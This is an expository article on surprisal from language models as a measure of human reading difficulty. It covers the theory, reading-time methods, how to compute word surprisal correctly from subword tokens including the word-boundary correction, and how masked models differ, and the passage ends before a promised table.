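# Language-model surprisal as a measure of human processing difficulty: computing it, choosing where to measure it, and comparing languages

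## What surprisal is and how it is linked to reading difficulty

Surprisal is a measure of how unexpected a word is in the place where it occurs. It equals the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon began in 1948. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use it to predict how long a reader will spend on each word of a text. For a word $w_t$ that follows the words $w_1$ to $w_{t-1}$, the definition is

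$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/32 has 5 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, whether from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1000 to 1/2000. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

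Probabilities multiply along a sentence, so surprisals add. A single word's surprisal can also be split into parts that reflect more abstract expectations. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, give the example of "who" at the start of a relative clause. Its surprisal is the surprisal of a relative clause appearing there plus the surprisal of that clause beginning with "who" rather than, for example, "that".

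The probabilities come from a language model, a system that assigns a probability to any string of words. Most current models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* that a word's surprisal is also its contribution to the quantity that training is designed to minimise, so any model that predicts text supplies surprisals as a by-product.

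### Why effort should grow with surprisal

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) introduced the claim that a word's surprisal measures the effort of processing it. Hale imagined a reader who considers every grammatical analysis of the sentence at once, and whose effort at each new word comes from discarding the analyses it rules out. To measure that effort, Hale took the total probability of all analyses compatible with the sentence so far, divided the total before the new word by the total after it, and took the logarithm. The ratio is one over the word's probability given the preceding words, so its logarithm is the word's surprisal.

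Hale's test case was "the horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence, meaning that its opening leads readers into an analysis that a later word rules out. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" forces them to reinterpret the opening as "the horse that was raced past the barn". Using a small grammar whose main rule probabilities came from parsed newspaper text, Hale computed a surprisal of about 5.9 bits at "fell" and no more than 1 bit at any earlier word. A second pair of sentences isolated the effect of the ambiguity. The surprisal of "resigned" is about 6.7 bits in "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" and about 5.9 bits when "who was" comes before "told" and blocks the wrong analysis early. Surprisal is higher in the ambiguous version, as expected, but it is unclear whether a difference of 0.8 bits is large enough to explain what readers experience.

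Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which appeared in print in 2008, reached the same quantity from a different starting point. Levy's reader holds a probability distribution over complete structures, meaning whole sentences together with their analyses, and updates it at every word. The only assumption about difficulty is that it equals the size of the update. Levy measured that size with relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each structure's new and old probability. Write $P_k$ for the distribution after $k$ words. When word $k+1$ arrives, the structures that do not contain it drop to zero, and all the survivors grow by the same factor, $1/P_k(w_{k+1})$, so that they sum to one again. Because the factor is the same for every survivor, the average collapses:

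$$D(P_{k+1} \,\|\, P_k) = \sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = -\log_2 P_k(w_{k+1})$$

Suppose a reader gives 7/8 of the probability to sentences that stop after "barn" and 1/8 to sentences that go on with "fell". On seeing "fell", the reader rules out the sentences that stop after "barn", and the remaining structures become eight times as probable. The size of this update is 3 bits, which is the surprisal of a word with probability 1/8. The reader doesn't have to calculate predictions separately, because they are implicit in the analyses the reader is already considering.

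If effort depends on surprisal alone, then two systems that give the same word probabilities make the same predictions about effort, however differently they represent the sentence. Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" for this reason. Researchers can therefore use models with no explicit grammar, but a good fit to reading times then reveals little about the representations behind it. Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's surprising about surprisal*, used simulations to argue similarly that surprisal fits human data well, but that relying on it exclusively can lead researchers to mistaken theories of mechanism.

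Another weakness of the proof is that Levy's structures include the words themselves, so a rare synonym produces a large update even when the reader's interpretation of the sentence has barely changed. Vigly, Qian and colleagues, in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, question the theory at this point, where a word's surprisal may not match how much the reader revises beliefs about meaning. One can also accept that surprisal matters without accepting the bottleneck, since word frequency, the distance between related words and garden-path constructions may all add difficulty of their own.

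### How researchers measure reading

In self-paced reading, the participant presses a button to reveal the words one at a time, and the computer records the time between presses. In the maze task, the participant sees two words at each step and must pick the one that can continue the sentence, and the computer records how long each choice takes. Eye tracking leaves the text on the screen and records where the eyes rest and for how long. Each rest is called a fixation.

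Eye tracking gives several measures of reading time for each word. First fixation duration is how long the first fixation on the word lasts. Gaze duration is the total time the eyes rest on the word before first leaving it. Total time also includes any later returns to the word. Some studies prefer go-past time, which runs until the reader moves on to the right and so includes any backtracking the word sets off. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, concentrate on gaze duration because they expect first fixations to reflect mostly the recognition of the word, with little influence from context, while later words can affect total time by sending the reader back. Surprisal effects nevertheless appear in first fixation duration, gaze duration and total time in *OneStop*, an eye-tracking dataset from 360 readers of English that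 Berzak and colleagues released in 2025.

Readers skip some words, and studies handle these words differently. Wilcox and colleagues recorded a reading time of zero milliseconds for skipped words, while Smith and Levy excluded them. Either method is defensible, but a millisecond figure from one study can't be applied directly to the other.

A word's difficulty can also affect reading times on the words after it, which is called spillover. Its extent depends on the task. In the eye-tracking data that Smith and Levy analysed, an improbable word slowed readers on that word and the next one. In their self-paced reading data, readers slowed little or not at all on the improbable word itself; the slowdown began on the next word and lasted through the third word after it. The total slowdown was nearly the same in both tasks. Measuring reading times only on the improbable word would therefore have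 missed most or all of the effect in self-paced reading.

### The linking function

A linking function is the rule that converts surprisal into predicted reading time. The simplest is linear, with each bit of surprisal adding a fixed number of milliseconds to the time the word would take anyway. Hale and Levy proposed that effort is proportional to surprisal, but in 2001 nobody had good evidence on the shape of the relation. A reasonable alternative was that readers guess each word before seeing it and lose a fixed amount of time when the guess is wrong. Average reading time would then fall linearly as the word's probability rose. Words with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand would take almost the same time to read, because the guess would nearly always be wrong for both. If reading time is instead linear in surprisal, the less probable word takes longer by the number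 of milliseconds that correspond to 3.3 bits.

Settling the question requires reading times for improbable words, so Smith and Levy set out to include them. They used eye-tracking records from ten people who each read about 50,000 words of British newspaper text, and self-paced reading times from 35 students who read American English passages. They estimated each word's probability with a trigram model, which predicts mainly from the two preceding words. They then fitted a curve that could take almost any smooth shape, controlling for word length and frequency. Reading time increased linearly with surprisal, from near-certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million, a range of about 20 bits. The step from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand changed reading time as much as the step from one in a hundred to one in ten. Adding a term for curvature did not improve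 the fit.

Smith and Levy also offered a reason why reading time should rise linearly with surprisal. If people process a word in small pieces, and the time each piece takes depends on how predictable it is, then the word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities and its processing time is the sum of their times. With enough pieces, the total time approaches a logarithm of the word's probability, almost regardless of how time depends on predictability for a single piece.

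Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) instead found that reading time was linear in raw probability. They used carefully constructed sentences in self-paced reading, and estimated probabilities by asking people to guess the next word. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) pooled six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points from self-paced reading, the maze task and eye tracking. A relation linear in surprisal predicted unseen data better than one linear in probability, and better than curves that bend either way. Surprisal also predicted reading times better when they reanalysed the 2021 data with probabilities from the language model GPT-2. In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the 2021 sentences again with eye tracking. They found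 the logarithmic pattern in first fixation and gaze duration, most clearly with GPT-2's estimates, which can distinguish between low probabilities.

There is now strong evidence for English that reading time is not linear in raw probability, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear in surprisal. Mildly curved relations often fit nearly as well as a straight line in the data of Shain and colleagues, and a curve that steepens at high surprisal fitted one large self-paced reading dataset better.

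### Whose probability?

The formula does not specify which distribution $p$ comes from, and papers differ on this. Wilcox and colleagues define surprisal with the true distribution of words in the language. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) defines it with the distribution in the reader's head, which it calls the human language model. Nobody can observe either distribution, so both papers substitute a trained language model's estimate, which makes the three distributions easy to confuse.

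A reader's expectations, the statistics of the language and a model's estimates can differ a good deal. In medical writing, "infarction" is very likely after "myocardial". A cardiologist expects it, but many other readers expect nothing in particular, and a model's estimate depends on how much medical text was in its training data. Surprisal theory is about the reader's expectations. The statistics of the language are relevant because experience with the language presumably shapes those expectations, and the model's estimates serve as a stand-in for them. Smith and Levy state explicitly that their trigram model is not a theory of how people predict. They argue only that its estimates should be similar to the brain's because both systems are geared towards predicting text accurately.

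That argument has limits. A model's training data may include the test passages, in which case they will be less surprising to the model than to any first-time reader. Shain and colleagues raise this worry about GPT-3. Kiegeland and colleagues adjusted GPT-2 models directly so that their surprisals would fit English reading times better. The fit improved, but the models became worse at predicting text. Predicting text well and fitting reading times well are evidently different goals, at least for models of this kind.

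A cloze task estimates word probabilities directly from readers. People see the start of a sentence and supply the next word, and the share who give a particular word estimates its probability. For example, over 90 per cent continue "The children went outside to" with "play". But a sample of ordinary size cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, because nobody produces either word. On the one dataset where Shain and colleagues could compare the two methods, GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times at least as well as cloze surprisal did, and significantly better on some measures. A language model is therefore a usable substitute for the reader, but when its surprisals fail to predict reading times, the theory may be wrong or the model may be a poor substitute.

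### Predictive power

Long words and rare words take longer to read, and they also tend to be less predictable, so a raw correlation between surprisal and reading time proves little. The standard test compares two regressions. The baseline predicts each word's reading time from its length and frequency, usually with the same properties of the preceding words to absorb spillover. The target regression has all of these and surprisal as well. The researcher fits both on one part of the data and then asks how probable each makes the reading times in the part held back. With $y_t$ for the observed reading time of word $t$, and $f$ for the probability density a regression gives it, the gain over $N$ held-out words is

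$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\log f_{\text{target}}(y_t) - \log f_{\text{baseline}}(y_t)\right]$$

This gain is called predictive power. A positive value means that surprisal helps predict reading times beyond what length and frequency can predict, and Wilcox and colleagues found one in all eleven languages they tested. A value of zero can mean that no relation exists, or that the regression assumes the wrong form for the relation and so misses it. Slightly negative values also occur, when the regression has used the extra predictor to fit noise.

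The gain from adding surprisal depends on what the baseline already includes, so figures from studies with different controls are not comparable. For example, *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) includes in its baseline the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, the word's position in the sentence, and surprisal from a simple model that sees only the previous word. Its gain from neural-model surprisal is therefore only what that measure adds beyond the simpler surprisal and the other controls.

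Predictive power also doesn't depend on the scale of the surprisal values. If every value doubled, the regression would halve its estimate of milliseconds per bit, and predictive power would stay the same. A model can therefore rank highly on this test even if its surprisals, converted at a fixed number of milliseconds per bit, predict slowdowns that are much too large or too small.

### What a study has to get right

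An error in an early step of a study affects every later step. Researchers must first compute each word's surprisal correctly from a left-to-right model, which predicts each token only from the tokens before it. If they use a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, the scores will also depend on words the reader has not yet reached. They must then choose a particular model, and the one that predicts text best is not necessarily the best model of a human reader. For an ambiguous sentence, they must also choose the words over which to measure the effect, starting with the first word that rules out one interpretation.

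The study can only then convert bits into milliseconds and compare the predicted slowdown with the observed one. Surprisal does not fully account for the slowdown in garden-path sentences. To compare languages, the study also needs a unit of measurement that makes sense when one language expresses in a single word what another spreads over several, and it has to allow for languages that put the deciding word earlier or later in the sentence. It must also establish whether bits from different languages' models are comparable, since the English model may have been trained on forty times as much text as the Turkish one.

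## Computing a word's surprisal from a left-to-right model

A left-to-right model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a reading study needs them for words. The researcher first splits the text into tokens with the model's tokeniser, then runs the model once over the whole sequence. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The researcher takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually follows, then adds up these values for the tokens in each word to get the word's surprisal.

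Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to notice. The model's output at the fourth token is a prediction of the fifth, so a researcher who forgets the shift gives every token the wrong value. Most software returns natural logarithms, which give surprisal in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Values left in nats but treated as bits are about 30 per cent too low. This mistake doesn't change surprisal's predictive power, but it makes any prediction in milliseconds per bit wrong.

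### Why the surprisals of tokens add up

Tokenisers keep common words whole and split many rarer ones. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, splits "matron" into "␣mat" and "ron", where ␣ stands for a space. By the chain rule of probability, the two tokens together have the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For a word with tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ after a context $c$, this gives

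$$-\log_2 p(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid c, x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The surprisals of tokens therefore add up within a word, just as those of words do along a sentence.

Suppose a model gives "␣mat" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "ron" a probability of 0.4. The probability of "matron" is the product, 0.008, and its surprisal is the sum of the two tokens' surprisals, 6.97 bits. Averaging the tokens' surprisals would give 3.48 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. "Matron" would then look far more predictable than its first token, which has a surprisal of 5.64 bits. The average falls whenever a word ends in an easily predicted fragment, so it would distort the values of the long, rare words that tokenisers split most. The sum doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If another model stored "matron" as one token and gave it a probability of 0.008,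 its surprisal would still be 6.97 bits.

Summing is still the usual practice. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) applies it even to Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

Another shortcut is to use only the surprisal of each word's first token, which leaves out the surprisal of any later tokens. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, examined the same shortcut in a related measure, contextual entropy, which is the expected surprisal of the next word before the reader sees it. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible word, so most studies use the model's distribution over the first token instead. Clark and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 512 whole words at each position, summed the surprisals of each word's tokens, and averaged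 the totals. The first-token values were too low throughout, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so the shortcut also distorts comparisons between kinds of word. Whole-word entropy improved the log-likelihood of self-paced reading times for Natural Stories, a set of ten English stories, by 72, compared with 29 for first-token entropy. In eye-tracking data, the improvements were small with either method, and the first-token version often did slightly better.

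### The missing end of the word

The sum is flawed for GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and many other models because their tokens include the space before a word. The token "␣mat" shows that a new word has begun but not that it has ended, which becomes clear only if the next token starts with a space. The probability of "␣mat" therefore includes all the cases in which "ron" follows and the word is "matron".

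Two papers pointed this out independently in 2024. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) proved that the resulting word probabilities can sum to more than one. If "␣mat" is certain to come next and "ron" is certain to follow it, multiplying token probabilities gives "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2, although only "matron" can occur.

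In ordinary text the error is less extreme but has the same direction. Oh and Schuler compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". "Matron" is plainly the better word here, yet GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, must give it the higher surprisal. The model splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", and the product of their probabilities can't exceed the probability of "mat" alone. Some of the oddness of "mat" shows up one word late, at "in". Although "in" is a normal word there, it receives a low probability because the model gives "ron" a high probability after "mat".

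Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the same correction as Oh and Schuler. Let $B$ be the event that the next token begins a new word or that the text ends. The probability we want is that $w_t$ is the next complete word, given that the words before it are complete. That is the probability of the earlier tokens, the tokens of $w_t$ and then $B$, divided by the probability of the earlier tokens and then $B$. Everything they share cancels, which leaves

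$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = p(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid w_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P(B \mid w_{<t}, w_t)}{P(B \mid w_{<t})}$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for the words before $w_t$. The numerator removes the cases in which the word continues. The denominator removes the cases in which the previous word would have continued, since the current word could not have started then.

In the invented example, "␣mat" has a probability of 0.02. Suppose the probability that a new word starts is 0.98 just before "mat" and 0.3 just after it. The corrected probability of "mat" is then 0.02 × 0.3 / 0.98, or about 0.006, and its surprisal rises from 5.64 to 7.35 bits. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.1, that word's uncorrected surprisal is 3.32 bits. Dividing its probability by 0.3, and assuming the word is certain to end where it does, lowers its surprisal to about 1.58 bits. The total for the two words falls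 by only 0.03 bits. If "matron" is also certain to end where it does, its surprisal hardly changes, going from 6.97 to 6.94 bits, and it is now more probable than "mat".

The correction mostly moves surprisal from a word to the one before it. If $b_t = -\log_2 P(B \mid w_{<t}, w_t)$ is the surprisal of the boundary after word $t$, the correction changes that word's surprisal by $b_t - b_{t-1}$. When these changes are summed over a sentence, all the boundary terms cancel except the first and the last. Perplexity therefore barely changes, and a researcher who looks only at totals will miss the problem.

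Applying the correction takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already given a probability to every possible next token and the researcher only has to add up the probabilities of those that begin with a space. The correction has the largest effect where the model gives a space a low probability, for example at the end of a clause where a comma is likely, and in models with little training, which predict word boundaries poorly. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words instead of the beginnings mostly avoid the problem, and for them the plain product is correct.

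### What the correction does to reading-time predictions

Many published results use uncorrected surprisals. Pimentel and Meister list several, including the six-dataset analysis by Shain and colleagues. To measure the effect of the correction, they recomputed surprisals from eleven models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They used self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and the Brown corpus, and eye-tracking data from Provo and Dundee. Smith and Levy's results came from Brown and Dundee. The correction raised predictive power in all 44 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains were small, between about 3 and 8 per cent on Provo and no more than about 1.5 per cent elsewhere. Only three gains were individually significant, though the improvement across all the models together was significant on each dataset. The pattern was the same in seven other languages, with surprisals from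 a multilingual model.

Oh and Schuler found the opposite. They tested Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training, on Natural Stories and on go-past times from Dundee. Corrected surprisals fit the reading times less well, especially for models trained on about 256 to 1,000 batches of text. At 1,000 batches, where Pythia's surprisals fit reading times best, the correction made the fit significantly worse on both datasets. It also reduced the slowdown that surprisal predicts in some garden-path sentences.

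Oh and Schuler suggest that the two papers' results differ because they used different regressions with different baseline predictors. Pimentel and Meister averaged each word's reading time over participants and controlled for the three preceding words. Oh and Schuler fitted individual readers' times and, for the eye-tracking data, controlled for factors such as whether the reader had fixated the previous word. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the correction moves surprisal between neighbouring words, and regressions differ in how much they allow for one word's surprisal to affect the time spent on the next.

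Neither result affects whether the correction is right, because a set of word probabilities that sums to two is wrong even if it fits reading times slightly better. A small difference in fit between two studies may come from how they handled the word boundary, so studies should report how they handled it.

### Which word the space belongs to

Oh and Schuler also argue that the correction better matches what readers know. In self-paced reading, a person who sees "mat" alone on the screen knows that the word is complete and that the next button press will bring a new one. The uncorrected model still assigns some probability to "ron" coming next, which would make the word "matron". In eye tracking, readers can see the space to the right of the word they are looking at, and they use it to plan their next eye movement.

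Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, reject this argument. They reply that a reader in a self-paced experiment knows equally well that a space came before the word, so the reader's knowledge gives no reason to count the space after a word but not the one before it. In their view, the experimenter decides where the space belongs when choosing which stretches of text are the regions of interest. Eye-tracking researchers have traditionally put the space before a word in that word's region, because readers' eyes tend to land a little to the left of the word's centre. Provo and MECO, a multilingual eye-tracking corpus, instead split the blank on the screen in half and assign each half to the nearer word. The space character in the text can't be halved, so the analyst has to assign it to one word or the other. Giulianelli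 and colleagues regard this choice as an empirical question.

They object more broadly that tokens have no place in the theory. Experimenters write their sentences without regard to any model's tokeniser, and the regions they measure are strings of characters. On this view, it makes sense to convert the token model into a character model first, then compute the surprisal of whatever string the experiment requires.

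The point about the reader's knowledge weakens one reason for the correction. The proof still holds, because it concerns only the arithmetic of word probabilities, not what readers see.

### Converting a token model into a character model

The probability that a text begins with certain characters is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that could produce them, and there are usually many. The last token may run past the end of the string, so "␣match" and "␣matter" both count towards the string "␣mat". The same characters can also be split into tokens in different ways. GPT-2 normally splits "footprint" into "foot" and "print", but it could also produce it as "foot", "pr", "in" and "t", or in hundreds of other ways.

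For a character string $\sigma$, let $C(\sigma)$ be the set of token sequences that cover $\sigma$ but would no longer cover it without their last token. This condition ensures that each possible text counts only once. Then

$$P(\text{text begins with } \sigma) = \sum_{\delta \in C(\sigma)} \;\prod_{i} p(\delta_i \mid \delta_1 \ldots \delta_{i-1})$$

where $\delta_1, \delta_2$ and so on are the tokens in the sequence $\delta$. To get the surprisal of a stretch of text in its context, the researcher computes this probability twice, once for the context and the stretch together and once for the context alone, and takes the negative logarithm of the ratio.

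In the invented example, suppose that "␣match" has a probability of 0.01 and "␣matter" 0.005, and that all other sequences are negligible. The string "␣mat" then has a probability of 0.035 and a surprisal of 4.84 bits. This third value for "mat" is valid, but it is the surprisal of the string "␣mat" regardless of what follows it.

Pimentel and Meister's reply to Giulianelli and colleagues starts from this difference. They argue that no single string of characters is equivalent to a word. Even "mat␣" isn't, because the word "mat" can also stand before a comma or at the end of a text. The researcher has to decide which characters can end a word and then add up the probabilities of "mat" followed by each of them. If only a space can end a word, the sequences that remain in the example have a probability of 0.02 × 0.3, and dividing by 0.98 for the end of the previous word again gives a surprisal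 of 7.35 bits. Pimentel and Meister therefore regard the two methods as complementary.

A later paper by some of the people behind the character proposal supports them on this point. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can choose which word a space belongs to, but they have to score the end of each word. Its example is a language with just two words, "a" and "ab", each with probability 1/2. Scoring only the letters gives "a" a probability of 1, because both words begin with it. English has many pairs like this, including "the" and "there" or "in" and "into".

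They also tried both ways of assigning the space, scoring the word's end each time, on the English part of MECO, in which 46 people read twelve short encyclopedia texts. For gaze duration, surprisal improved the log-likelihood by 1.68 thousandths of a nat per observation when the space belonged to the word before it and by 1.41 when it belonged to the word after it. For total time, the gains were 2.91 and 3.00, respectively. For first fixation duration, the gain was significant only when the space belonged to the preceding word. These results give little reason to prefer either assignment, and they are not strictly comparable because moving the space also moves any fixations on it from one word to the other.

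The sum over token sequences can be too large to compute exactly, so researchers keep only the most probable sequences, which makes the estimated probability too low by an unknown amount. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, instead choose at random which sequences to keep and weight them so that the estimate is right on average. When they redid the MECO analysis this way, the total surprisal of the corpus fell by 106 nats (about 153 bits), which is less than a tenth of a bit per word over roughly 2,000 words. The conclusions did not change.

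Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the conversion beyond characters to any unit that a finite-state transducer, a simple rule-following machine, can produce from the model's tokens. Computing a full distribution over the next unit is still slow, at 10 to 20 bytes a second. But with words defined by spaces, Kiegeland and colleagues scored about 200 characters a second on one graphics card and finished all twelve texts in little more than a minute. With more elaborate rules for dividing words, scoring took nearly 19 minutes. For a study that needs only the surprisals of whole words separated by spaces, the correction described in the previous sections is much simpler and gives nearly the same values.

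### Focal areas

The character model is more useful when the relevant text is not a whole word. Giulianelli and colleagues call the string whose surprisal serves as the predictor the focal area. It must overlap with the region of interest, where the researcher measures reading time, but the two don't have to be identical.

A reader who skips "control" in "Anne lost control and laughed" decides to do so while looking at an earlier word, when only the first few letters of "control" are clear enough to identify. The surprisal of "con" might therefore predict skipping better than the surprisal of the whole word. The token model can't give the surprisal of "con" directly, because "con" is only part of a token.

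Giulianelli and colleagues compared four kinds of focal area:

- the whole region;
- its first three characters;
- as many of its first characters as a reader could probably identify from the usual landing position on the previous word, allowing for a view of seven or eight characters to the right;
- the whole region plus a look ahead at the next three to seven characters or the entire next region.

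They tested each with the space before the word and with the space after it. They computed surprisals with the smallest GPT-2 model and took reading data from native English speakers in four eye-tracking corpora: UCL (sentences from novels), Provo (short passages of several kinds), MECO, and CELER (newspaper sentences). They measured predictive power as the gain in $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains in held-out data.

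The clearest result was that, in CELER, the surprisal of a word's first three characters predicted how often readers skipped it better than the surprisal of any other focal area. The surprisal of the whole region improved predictions least, by about half as much. Provo showed the same trend more weakly. Since readers can see the start of a word before deciding whether to skip it, this fits the view that they skip words they have partly read rather than words they have guessed from context.

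Results for reading times varied between corpora. In UCL, extending the focal area into the next word improved predictions of first fixation, gaze duration and total time. In CELER, it improved predictions of total time, but no focal area significantly predicted first fixation or gaze duration. In Provo and MECO, the surprisal of a word's first few characters predicted reading times about as well as the surprisal of the whole word.

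Part of each of these gains comes from the two previous words. The baseline regression contained only the length and frequency of the current word, while the target regression added the surprisal of the focal area and the length, frequency and surprisal of the two previous words. Comparisons between focal areas are still fair, because every target regression had the same additions. But with ten focal areas, two positions for the space and several reading measures, some option will do best in any dataset by chance. The finding about skipping is the most convincing because earlier experiments had already pointed to the first three letters. For look-ahead areas, it is safer to choose the span before seeing the reading times.

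### Settings that change the values

#### The first word of a text

The first token of a text has nothing before it, so the model gives it no probability unless the researcher puts a start-of-text marker in front of it. The first word also usually has no space before it. GPT-2 uses different tokens for "Hale" at the start of a text and "␣Hale" in the middle, and adding a space to make them match changes the probability. For the first word, the denominator of the boundary correction must therefore include tokens without a leading space instead of those with one. A similar problem occurs in the middle of Spanish texts, where a word that follows "¿" has no space before it.

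Kiegeland and colleagues see a deeper problem with these special cases, because under the formal assumptions behind the correction, "Hale" at the start of a text and "Hale" later in it count as two different words. Most reading studies can avoid the issue by leaving out the affected words. Giulianelli and colleagues drop the first region of every text, and Oh and Schuler exclude the first and last words of every sentence.

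#### Punctuation

Corpora that divide text at spaces treat "mat," with its comma as one region, so the researcher has to decide whether to include the comma's surprisal in the region's total. The same decision affects the boundary correction. If only spaces separate words, then "mat" and "mat," are different words, and only tokens that begin with a space count towards $B$. If punctuation also ends a word, then commas and full stops count too. Suppose the model in the invented example gives punctuation a probability of 0.2 after "mat". With the same model and sentence, counting punctuation as a boundary raises the boundary probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the surprisal of "mat" from 7.35 to 6.61 bits.

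No fixed list of word-ending tokens works in every case. A comma ends a word in "end, he said" but not in "1,000", and an apostrophe has different roles in "don't" and "cat's". Kiegeland and colleagues handle such cases with rules that look at the neighbouring characters. Others exclude every word with punctuation attached, which avoids the ambiguity but removes the ends of clauses, where readers are known to slow down and where the boundary correction matters most. Even tokenisers that mark the ends of words need a correction before punctuation, because many of them omit the mark there.

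Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue more generally that assumptions about representation enter the calculation of surprisal even when researchers ignore them. What counts as a word is one such assumption. Researchers can't avoid making it, but they can state which rule they used and apply the same rule to surprisal, word length and frequency. Standard frequency lists often strip punctuation, so the surprisal of a region such as "mat," may include the comma while its frequency doesn't.

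#### The amount of preceding context

The formula conditions on all the preceding text, but the researcher decides how much of it the model sees. The natural rule is to give the model the same context the reader had. The sentences in UCL make sense in isolation, so each can be treated as a separate text. For a word in a Provo passage, the context should be the whole passage up to that word. Resetting the context at each sentence would make a name or topic repeated from the previous sentence look more surprising than it was to the reader.

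Longer texts can exceed the model's token limit. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, and the stories in Natural Stories average about 1,000 words, which is often more than 1,024 tokens. If the researcher cuts a story into separate blocks, the words at the start of each new block lose nearly all their context and their surprisals rise sharply. The researcher can avoid this by starting each new block with the second half of the previous one and keeping only the surprisals of the words that weren't in the previous block.

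Giving the model more context may not bring its surprisal values closer to readers' expectations. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that a word's frequency, and its probability given only the word before it, help predict reading times even when the regression already includes surprisal from a neural model. They help more as the neural models get better at predicting text. Readers may rely on nearby words more heavily than these models do. Researchers who shorten the model's context to imitate this are testing a claim about human memory as well as one about surprisal, and should present their results that way.

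## Scoring words with a masked model

A masked model is trained on text in which a mask symbol replaces some of the tokens, and it learns to guess the originals from the text on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa is a later masked model, trained on about nine times as much text.

Scoring a word works the same way. The researcher replaces the word with the mask symbol, runs the model on the sentence, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the original word. For word $t$ in a sentence of $T$ words, the result is

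$$-\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1},\, w_{t+1} \ldots w_T)$$

This is the word's pseudo-surprisal, measured in bits like surprisal. Some papers call it surprisal, so a reader may have to check which kind of model produced the numbers.

### Why the total is not the sentence's probability

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, added up these log probabilities to score whole sentences. They made one copy of the sentence for each token, hid a different token in each copy, and summed the results. The total is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

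$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

where $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token $t$. It looks like the sum that gives a sentence's log probability in a left-to-right model, but here every token helps to predict every other.

In a language with only two sentences, "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 1/2, the surprisal of either sentence is 1 bit. A perfect masked model assigns probability 1 to "San" given "Francisco", and probability 1 to "Francisco" given "San", so the sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood is zero. The same is true of "Los Angeles". If these totals were log probabilities, the two sentences' probabilities would sum to 2 instead of 1.

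Salazar and colleagues found a similar gap with real models. GPT-2 gives "San" 11.2 bits and "Francisco" 1.4 bits, a total of about 12.5. RoBERTa also gives "Francisco" about 1.4 bits, but it gives "San" only 0.01 because "Francisco" is in its input. A better model would not close the gap. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) shows how to calculate masked probabilities exactly from an artificial grammar, but even exact values do not multiply to the probability of a sentence. A masked model's pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated from its average score per token, is therefore not comparable with a left-to-right model's perplexity.

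In audiobook transcripts, GPT-2's average surprisal fell as the preceding context grew, while BERT's average scores stayed roughly level until they rose at the last word of the sentence. BERT scores the second word of a text using the whole rest of the sentence, whereas a reader at that point has only the first word as context.

### Words of several tokens

Adding up token scores gives the right surprisal for a word in a left-to-right model, but in a masked model it can make a rare word look almost certain. For example, BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. If the researcher hides only "so", the model still sees "##uven ##ir" and can easily guess the missing piece.

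The table gives invented probabilities for "souvenir" at the end of "The traveler lost the souvenir", with three ways of hiding its tokens.

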